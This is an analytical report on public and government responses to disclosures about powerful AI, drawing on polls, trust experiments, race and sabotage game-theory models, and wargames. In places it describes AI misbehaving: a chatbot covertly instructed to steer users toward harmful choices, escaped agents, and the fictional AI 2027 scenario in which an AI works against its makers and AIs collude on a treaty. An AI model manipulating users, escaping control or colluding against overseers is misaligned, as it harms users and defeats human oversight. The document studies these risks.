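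Stephanie Stewart, a Utah teacher whom the Associated Press interviewed for its poll story, uses AI to create assignments and help with tests. But she is deeply concerned about what it does to children and frustrated that Trump opposes regulating it. People can use AI and still have serious concerns about it, so the fact that ChatGPT has a billion users is not reliable evidence that they are satisfied with it.

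### What happens when people learn that AI was involved

Experiments can separate the effect of a disclosure from that of other news, which polls cannot easily do. In most of these experiments, researchers tell only some participants that a text or service involved AI, then compare how much each group trusts it. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 such experiments. According to a summary in *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), people consistently had less trust in individuals and organisations that admitted using AI, mainly because they saw the practice as less legitimate. The loss of trust was smaller among people who already liked AI.

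Akpinar and colleagues' experiment suggests that people react to the idea of AI as well as to what it produces. They asked 69 readers, most of whom had or were pursuing doctorates, to judge summaries of research papers. The readers could not reliably tell which summaries AI had written. They gave the highest ratings to summaries written by a person and edited by AI, but their beliefs about who wrote a summary also affected their ratings.

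More detailed disclosure does not necessarily increase trust. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed 40 people news articles with no label, a one-line label saying that AI had helped, or a paragraph describing what the AI did and how editors had checked it. Only the paragraph lowered trust in the articles and willingness to subscribe, yet about two-thirds of the participants said they preferred detailed labels. The experiment was small and could have missed a slight effect of the short label, but it does show that people can prefer detailed disclosure and still trust an article less when they get it.

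*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a hazard disclosure. The researchers had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on everyday subjects such as managing money. They had secretly told the chatbot to push each person towards a harmful choice, such as a risky investment. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of the participants began to see warnings that named its tactics and hidden aims. The others saw no warnings during the conversation. At the end, the researchers told everyone what the chatbot had been doing.

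People who were given the warnings moved 3.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 15.3 points for people who weren't. But trust in AI assistants in general had fallen in both groups by the end, even though each person had used only one bad chatbot. If the same thing happens outside the laboratory, a scandal at one AI company would also reduce trust in its competitors.

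No group talked to an honest chatbot, so nobody can tell how much of the fall in trust came from the revelation and how much from an unpleasant conversation. The researchers also measured trust within minutes, and people may well have gone back to their usual assistant the next day with their old opinion of it.

These experiments provide little evidence about how the public would receive a powerful AI. Someone who reads an AI label on a news article is judging whether the writer was honest and careful, and loses only a few minutes if the article is bad. News that a company has a system able to break into power stations raises different questions, such as who controls it, whether an enemy has one too, and whether anyone can stop it. People also cannot opt out of the effects of a powerful AI the way they can ignore a newspaper they distrust. Public opinion research has hardly studied such systems.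 *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that AGI was almost absent from them.

### What makes a risk feel unacceptable

Older research on other dangers may be a better guide. From the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear reactors. In one study, American students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings mostly followed the number of deaths. The students were also responding to other qualities, which Slovic grouped into two:

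- **Dread.** People fear a hazard more if it could kill many at once, if they cannot control it or choose to avoid it, and if those at risk are not those who benefit.
- **Unfamiliarity.** People also worry about hazards that are new, invisible, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by scientists.

Slovic found that dread had more influence than unfamiliarity on how strictly people wanted the government to regulate a hazard. He also found that people who see large benefits in a technology tend to see smaller risks in it. He argued that trust in the institutions managing a risk is much easier to destroy than to build. Biały and colleagues found similar patterns for AI. People support it more readily in medical diagnosis than in surveillance, and those who trust an institution tend to trust the AI it uses.

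These ideas fit the earlier disclosures fairly well. The table is a rough judgement based on the history, because nobody surveyed these qualities at the time.

| Disclosure | What people could dread | Whom they had to trust | Benefit they could see | Public reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Whole cities destroyed | Their own government, just after winning a war | The end of the war | Approval in the United States |
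| Gene splicing in Cambridge, 1976 | An invisible germ escaping nearby | Harvard's scientists, who disagreed among themselves | None yet | Alarm, then acceptance with local rules |
| Test-tube baby, 1978 | A deformed child | Doctors whom parents had chosen | A healthy baby | Approval within weeks |
| Dolly the sheep, 1997 | Cloned people | Unknown scientists anywhere | Almost none | Strong opposition to cloning people |

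Public reaction to the atomic bomb depended on more than dread. It was the most destructive weapon ever made, but Americans had reason to approve of it because they believed their own side controlled it and it had apparently just brought their soldiers home. The Japanese public had neither reason. Reactions to a powerful AI could be just as divided, with people in the country that holds it feeling safer and people in neighbouring countries feeling threatened.

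Chatbots and powerful AI differ on nearly all of these qualities, even though people call both "AI". A chatbot is familiar, its user chooses to open it, and its mistakes are usually small. A system that escapes its developer's control is unfamiliar, could harm everyone at once, and gives nobody a choice. So people can enjoy chatbots and dread such a system without contradicting themselves. But in Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

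In August 2026, Amodei described the public's hostility as "a crisis of trust". He wrote that an advertisement promising that AI would cure cancer would not help, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer" (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). He has an interest in blaming old suspicions of the technology industry instead of his own warnings. Still, the history supports him on cures, since insulin and healthy babies persuaded people as no campaign had. In Quinnipiac's March poll, too, Americans were almost evenly split on whether AI would do more good or harm in health care, while 64% expected more harm than good in education.

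But a cure would mainly show that AI is useful, which many people already accept. It would do less to reassure someone who fears losing their job or losing control over the technology. Pharmaceutical companies sell many effective drugs, but people still want a regulator to check them.

### Whether public opinion binds governments

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that in early 2026, 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Trump nevertheless rejected a slowdown in September and accepted a voluntary accord with AI companies.

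AP-NORC found that month that 31% of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI and 67% disapproved. These ratings may have little to do with AI. Ipsos had put his overall approval at 35% in early August, and his approval on the cost of living at 23%. People who dislike a president tend to dislike his policies on everything, so he could not count on winning many of them over by regulating AI.

Voters who cared about AI had no obvious party to support in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of those who identified with a party thought their own party was better equipped to deal with AI. The political scientist Matt Levendusky said in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* that either party could gain if it convinced the public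 that it had the right approach.

People also felt other issues more urgently than AI. In the early August poll, 48% said that the cost of living would be the most important factor in their vote. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still vote on the cost of living. By contrast, Birnbaum reported in March that AI industry investors and executives, such as Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had put tens of millions of dollars into electing candidates who favoured light regulation.

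Majority support in the polls makes it easier for a willing government to act, but does not force an unwilling one to, at least while opposing the majority loses it few votes. A president who proposed independent safety standards would start with the 86% support that Quinnipiac found, and would probably meet more resistance from companies than from voters. Truman did not have that kind of support in 1946 for giving up control of the bomb.

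Public opinion has more force in local disputes over data centres, because approving one is a specific decision for which residents can blame their town council. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed building one in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Enough local refusals could slow the growth of AI without any national law, though a developer that loses in one town can usually try another. The gene-splicing company that failed to convince Somerville's residents in 1980 built its laboratory elsewhere.

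## When governments cooperate after a disclosure and when they compete

Governments adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents within five months of Chernobyl, but four years after Hiroshima they still had no agreement on atomic energy, and the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. The table compares these two disclosures with eight others.

| Disclosure | Who disclosed it | What it revealed | First government response | Later response |
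|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | US government, by using it | Capability and hazard | Soviet crash programme | UN control plan failed; Soviet test in 1949 |
| Sputnik, 1957 | Soviet government | Capability | New US agencies, missile build-up | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 |
| Ozone loss, 1974 | Two chemists | Hazard | Little for a decade | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Gene splicing, 1974 | Scientists doing the work | Hazard | US research rules | Looser rules; secret Soviet weapons work |
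| Chernobyl, 1986 | Swedish plant staff, then Moscow | Hazard | Two conventions | Industry inspection scheme |
| Dolly the sheep, 1997 | A newspaper, days before the scientists | Capability few people wanted | National bans, European protocol | No binding UN treaty |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | OpenAI, by releasing it | Capability | Italian ban, Bletchley Declaration | EU rules; looser summit texts |
| DeepSeek's R1, 2025 | DeepSeek | Capability | Bans on the app for officials | Rival national AI plans |
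| Claude Mythos, 2026 | A leak, then Anthropic | Capability and hazard | Separate emergency meetings | US shutdown order; no common rule |
| Escaped agents and calls to slow down, 2026 | OpenAI, then AI developers and their staff | Hazard | US refusal to slow down | US–China dialogue, tighter chip limits |

Governments acted jointly more often after disclosures of a hazard than after disclosures of a capability. But the warnings of 2026 led to little more than a promise to talk, and the atomic bomb led to an arms race even though its danger was obvious. Governments also consider what they could gain by going ahead while others hold back. A simple example from game theory shows how fear and potential gain together affect their decisions.

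### A choice between racing and restraint

In this example, two states have learned that a powerful AI is possible. Each decides whether to race to build it or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers measure how good each result is for the state that is choosing.

| Your choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 2 |

Racing is better for each side whatever its rival does. It yields 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both sides therefore race and get 2, although they could each have had 4 if both had held back. Connor Martin saw this prisoner's dilemma among the AI companies in September 2026.

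Now suppose that a hazard disclosure convinces both states that whoever wins the race may lose control of its own AI. The value of racing alone falls from 5 to 3. A state should still race if its rival races, but it should now hold back if its rival holds back. Its choice depends on *p*, the probability that the rival will hold back. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so holding back is better if *p* is more than two-thirds.

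Fear of the technology changes the payoffs, while verification can change *p*, the probability a government assigns to its rival holding back. If *p* is 50%, the government expects a payoff of 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races. If inspections raise *p* to 80%, it expects 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing, so it holds back.

With the original payoffs, racing was better even against a rival that was certain to hold back, so confidence in the rival would not help. Inspectors could still help by catching a cheat early enough for the other state to start racing too. If they did so with probability *d*, the expected payoff from cheating would be 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, which is less than 4 once *d* is more than a third. Inspectors would have to be more reliable if cheating offered a larger gain. If a capability disclosure had raised the value of racing alone from 5 to 8, *d* would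 have to be more than two-thirds.

Both states also have to be afraid before they will cooperate. If only one of them lowers the value it places on racing alone to 3, the other still values it at 5 and races. The frightened state can predict this, so it races too, because it would get 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. This may partly explain why the warnings of 2026 had so little effect on policy. Dario Amodei and many of his colleagues had come to fear the technology itself, but President Trump still saw it as a prize that China might win.

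The numbers are invented, but RAND, an American research organisation, has used the same starting point for the United States and China. In its *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, yet each side does best by sabotaging the other. Adding powerful new weapons, surprise attacks or repeated rounds to the model makes the competition worse. Repetition usually makes cooperation easier, because a state can punish cheating in the next round, so this result must depend on the model's other assumptions.

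### Why a close race is dangerous

States and companies can also choose how carefully to race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this choice at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It has five rules:

1. Chance gives each team a capability, its skill at building AI, between 0 and a maximum called μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety.
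3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
4. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster for everyone.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

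For example, suppose two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) know each other's capabilities, and one is ahead by 0.25. If the leader chose complete safety, the follower could win by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.75. The leader would then cut its own level to stay ahead, and the follower would cut again. They stop when the leader's safety level reaches 0.25, because the follower could then win only by giving up all precautions, which would make disaster certain. The leader wins, and its AI has a 75% chance of causing a disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

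The model's most surprising result is about information. The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, μ = 2, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, μ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

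A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, has less reason to take risks than a team that knows it is weak, because it may well win without them. When every team's capability is known to all, teams that are far apart can be more careful, but closely matched teams neglect safety. The bottom row is an exception. Publishing everyone's capability is safer there than letting each team know only its own, because enmity is low and skill matters little compared with risk-taking.

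If the model is right, a company that announces a narrow lead could make both itself and its nearest rival more reckless. But the model assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of its structure and added luck. In their version, a state whose score is ahead by *k* wins with probability

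1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*mk*)),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. If *m* is 1, a state ahead by half a point wins 62% of the time. If *m* is 10, it wins more than 99% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

In both models, states are safest when they do not know even their own capability, and hostility makes a race more dangerous. The models differ on whether a state that knows its own capability should also learn its rival's. Armstrong and colleagues find that this usually raises the danger between hostile teams. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that it does so only when a lead is very decisive. In their main example, knowing both capabilities becomes more dangerous than knowing only one's own when *m* is about 6, where a half-point lead wins 95% of the time. When luck matters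 more, a small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning too little to justify the risk, even against a close rival.

The history of the atomic bomb gives some support to the idea of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. Once the estimates narrowed and a bomb looked achievable, the United States spent heavily and hid its results. The paper's other historical examples are less convincing. It treats South Africa's secret nuclear programme as a case of a small gap with a capable leader, but South Africa was far behind the superpowers.

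A lead in AI may be fairly decisive, since more computing power has produced better AI systems for years. If so, publishing rivals' abilities would be dangerous again. But in both models, each side chooses its safety level only once, while AI companies release new systems every few months and can respond to what their rivals do.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allow for this. In their model, two companies can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of the safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits forever. The outcome depends on how large that risk is:

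- If it is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by changing course alone, and lasting joint restraint from an equal start is not.
- If it is moderate, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each company expects of the other.
- If it is high, restraint can last and all-out racing cannot.

The two-state example works similarly. If racing alone is worth 5, both states race. If it is worth 3, both may race or both may hold back. If it is worth 3 and a joint race is so dangerous that it is worth −1 to each state, less than being left behind, each state does better by holding back whatever its rival does.

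Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new abilities for a while before releasing them, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly finds that when companies would stop only if their rivals did, and cannot monitor one another well, each waits for the other to give up first.

Information therefore helps rivals who can respond to it more than rivals who choose only once. Outside evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed would help if AI keeps advancing through many releases. If a single breakthrough decided the race, the older theoretical models would be a better guide, and news that two rivals were level just before the breakthrough could be very dangerous. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which used human players, also suggests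 that the trailing side needs watching.

All these models simplify what the players want. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both companies know how far safety research has got, which is one of the main things AI researchers disagree about. An article in Lawfare argues that AI competition is not a race because it has no finish line. This objection matters less for a model of continuous competition than for one with a single winner. It also matters for policy, because a government that expects no final winner can accept being second for a while.

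### Openness about what, and when

A developer with a powerful AI can reveal its code, abilities, safety methods or plans. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom reached a different conclusion about each.

| What the developer shares | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific methods and source code | More people can use and improve AI | Rivals catch up with the leader | Good in the short term, probably harmful near the end of a race |
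| Abilities and forecasts | Society can prepare | Rivals may race harder | Mixed |
| Safety methods | Everyone's AI gets safer | Sharing them may reveal other secrets | Good |
| Goals and governance | Outsiders can judge and trust the project | Little | Generally good |

His main argument against open code is that the leading developer needs time to make its AI safe. If that takes six months after the AI is finished, a developer with a year's lead can do the work and still be first, but one whose rivals have the same code cannot. Some safety measures could also make an AI much slower, and a leader in a close race could not use them without falling behind. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

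Openness also has advantages for safety. People fool themselves more easily about whether their AI is safe than about whether it works, so outside critics are especially useful for finding dangers. Rivals also have less reason to rush if they expect to share the benefits. Bostrom considered starting open and closing later, but noted that openness isn't a believable promise to share if the developer can go back on it.

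Supporters of openness hoped it would stop one group from taking control of the future. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. Supporters argued that if many people and groups had AI systems, no single system could do too much harm. Bostrom replied that systems built from the same code might all have the same flaw, and that nothing guarantees they would protect people from one another.

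He also expected openness about abilities to make a government takeover more likely, because officials could see when and where to step in. He thought openness about code would make a takeover harder, since more people in more countries could build the same thing. The cases of 2025 and 2026 fit this fairly well. Anthropic disclosed what Mythos could do but kept the model private, and the US government was soon deciding who could use it. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so foreign governments could ban the app but not the model.

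### The threat of sabotage

A disclosure might also provoke an attack. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if a state visibly tries to dominate the world with AI, its rivals will sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

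*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state that builds superintelligence could dominate all others if it controls the system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Because either outcome threatens a rival state's survival, the rival has a reason to act before the project succeeds. It could begin with spying, then secretly damage the AI's training, then launch open cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, and bomb the data centre as a last resort.

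Hendrycks and colleagues think that the builder could not prevent an attack on its data centre. Nobody can reliably defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building it underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. They therefore oppose a national project to build superintelligence modelled on the Manhattan Project, because the site would be visible to satellites and China would respond before the project was finished.

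They also doubt that a voluntary moratorium would work, because armies want the dangerous abilities that would trigger it, and nobody could check whether a rival had stopped. But they do not expect states to live with the threat of sabotage forever. States that want the benefits of better AI would have a reason to accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that check a facility and report only whether it is following the rules. In the two-state example, sabotage would lower the value of racing alone, and a state could learn from inspections when it had no need to attack.

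Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, an article in AI Frontiers, replies that the threat is self-defence, because pursuing dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war. Both descriptions can be accurate, and the practical question is whether the threat would keep the peace.

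There are good reasons to doubt that states could deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to attack each other's projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that each side would need to see what the other was doing and be able to stop it. It isn't obvious when an AI project becomes a bid for dominance, so a state could attack too late, or attack an ordinary data centre by mistake. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if developers learned to resist hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, and a state would have to choose between doing nothing and risking a war.

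The argument also depends on how much the winner would gain. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, lists the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination as the argument's first step. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, think a race is so dangerous because states expect the winner to gain a huge and lasting advantage. They want to make AI infrastructure more resilient, so that states have less to gain from conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues want the opposite, because their plan works only if AI projects stay vulnerable. They compare keeping them vulnerable to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences.

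The sabotage argument has limited historical support. American generals wanted to destroy the Soviet bomb programme in the 1940s, and officials considered crippling China's in the early 1960s, but the United States did neither. The computer worm Stuxnet did damage Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran was much weaker than the states suspected of the attack and had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Secret sabotage of a rival's AI seems quite possible, but an open attack by one nuclear power on another's data centres would break with a long record of restraint.

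### What happens in simulations

Some researchers ask people to act out future disclosures, because nobody can rerun history with a different one. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report on 43 games of Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

Usually 8 to 12 people play in four teams. Two teams represent governments, normally the United States and China, and two represent technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, such as passing a law or spying on a rival, and divides its research effort among AI projects. Teams can keep their choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. Near the end, a dice roll typically determines whether the most advanced AI is safe, with better odds for teams that invested in safety.

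Some patterns came up repeatedly:

- Companies told governments that safety was important but often neglected it themselves.
- Chinese companies sided with China and American ones with the United States.
- Spying and the theft of AI models were very common.
- In quite a few games, the side that was losing attacked to stop the winner from using its AI.
- Rivals often negotiated near the end, but last-minute agreements usually failed or led to cheating.

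The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time, and agreed on strict verification. The facilitators also saw governments act strongly on safety and then lose interest. The AI summits later followed a similar path from Bletchley to New Delhi.

Some of these results come partly from the rules. Governments usually fell behind, but the designers had deliberately made companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. The three facilitators also helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and wrote the paper. They completed a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games, and they do not count how often most of the patterns occurred. Most groups included people who worked on AI or were training to, and some games took place at conferences for effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest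 in AI risk.

RAND's exercises are closer to a disclosure because each begins with alarming news. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants advised the US president, with someone playing the national security adviser. They first heard from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had already reached what it considered to be AGI, and asked the government for help.

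Participants in the exercise who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back the Chinese programme. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Both groups had heard the same news, so the disclosure alone did not determine the response. Participants also spent much of their time asking whether the two claims were true, and wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. Nobody played the Chinese government as an equal side, so the exercise could not show whether China would have accepted an understanding.

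RAND ran another scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times with a simulated committee of the president's most senior security officials (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Rich Girven of RAND says the purpose of the series is preparedness, not prediction.

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, draws on forecasts and tabletop exercises. In October 2027, a whistleblower leaks a memo showing that the leading American company's secret AI may be working against its makers. The public is furious, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House responds by putting officials on a committee that oversees the company, and the story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee keeps racing against China, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the committee slows down, the company regains control of its AI, and the United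 States makes a deal with China. The racing ending also includes a deal with China, but the two countries' AI systems design that deal to serve themselves.

Real events have so far been milder than the scenario. Jacob Coxon's public resignation in September 2026 somewhat resembled the fictional leak, but the US government responded to that month's warnings with a voluntary accord. The scenario was more realistic in its prediction that officials would increase their control over a company without stopping its work, as they did with Anthropic over Mythos.

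Role-play and fiction are weak evidence about what governments would do. Players who start a war face no real consequences, and a game lasting a few hours cannot reproduce the elections, bureaucracies and friendships that slow real officials down. In fiction, the author decides what happens. Vivid details also make a story feel more likely, although each one makes it less likely to come true. But exercises can reveal gaps in a plan with little effort. For example, a government might discover that it doesn't know who would check a company's claim to have AGI, which is useful to learn even if the scenario is unlikely.

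### Which conditions fit the cases

Ten cases cannot separate the effects of several conditions that often occur together. They can still show which explanations have obvious exceptions.

Military value best fits the pattern of when governments cooperated and when they competed. A cloned sheep, a damaged ozone layer and a reactor explosion had no military use, and governments agreed on at least some limits or duties for each. Bombs and missiles were extremely useful to armies, and agreements to limit them came late or not at all. The Outer Space Treaty also fits this pattern, because it banned weapons that neither side much wanted. Gene splicing is an especially good test, because the Soviet Union thought germs could be useful weapons and pursued them in secret, while the United States did not.

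In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a large lead lets the leader be careful. But it does not make the leader more willing to share control. In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered terms that kept its advantage for as long as possible. It agreed with the Soviet Union to limit nuclear tests and weapons in space only after both had bombs and rockets. A laggard may also be dangerous, and *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another race model, suggests more reason to worry about one that is both capable and very hostile. In that model, a moderately hostile or weak laggard leaves a risky technology unused unless it catches up with the leader.

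Trump treats the American lead in AI as something to protect. A shorter lead might make him more willing to negotiate, but it would also leave less time for safety work. Whether he negotiates would depend largely on how much he thinks the lead is worth. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes the value of winning in a model where governments choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A government may accept that risk if the winner would take everything, but a pause looks much better if the loser would only be somewhat poorer.

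Verification matters most when a government has much to gain by cheating. Disagreement over inspection helped to defeat the plan for international control of the atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. A partial check was enough for the agreement on weapons in orbit. For the same reason, an agreement on reporting AI accidents is realistic now, while a limit on the pace of AI research would need much stronger checks. A government could also accept a weaker check if it could catch up quickly after discovering that its rival had cheated.

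Fear helps governments cooperate when they fear the same thing. Chernobyl, the damaged ozone layer and nuclear explosions in space threatened rivals alike. After 1945 both Washington and Moscow feared atomic war, but each mainly feared the other's bombs, which gave it a reason to build more. The Mythos announcement was a similarly weak basis for cooperation, because officials worried about who would use the model. An AI that escaped its makers' control and damaged both American and Chinese networks would be closer to a shared threat like Chernobyl, as long as the planned incident channel kept each government from mistaking the damage for an attack by the other.

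However, shared fear is not enough to make countries agree to large sacrifices. The Chernobyl conventions did not require any state to close a reactor. The Montreal Protocol required more, but companies were already finding substitutes for the gases it limited. A country that paused AI development would have no substitute for what it gave up, at least until researchers found a way to make more advanced systems safely.

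An agreement is easier to organise among a few actors, but rivals may still not want one. In 1946, only two states really had to agree on the bomb, and they failed. Gene-splicing researchers were few enough in 1974 to pause their work together, but by 2018 there were too many CRISPR users to do the same. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, increasing the number of bitterly hostile teams from two to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67% when everyone's capabilities are public and μ is 2.

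An agreement on frontier AI could start with a handful of companies in two countries, but it would cover less each time a developer published the weights of a model close to the frontier.
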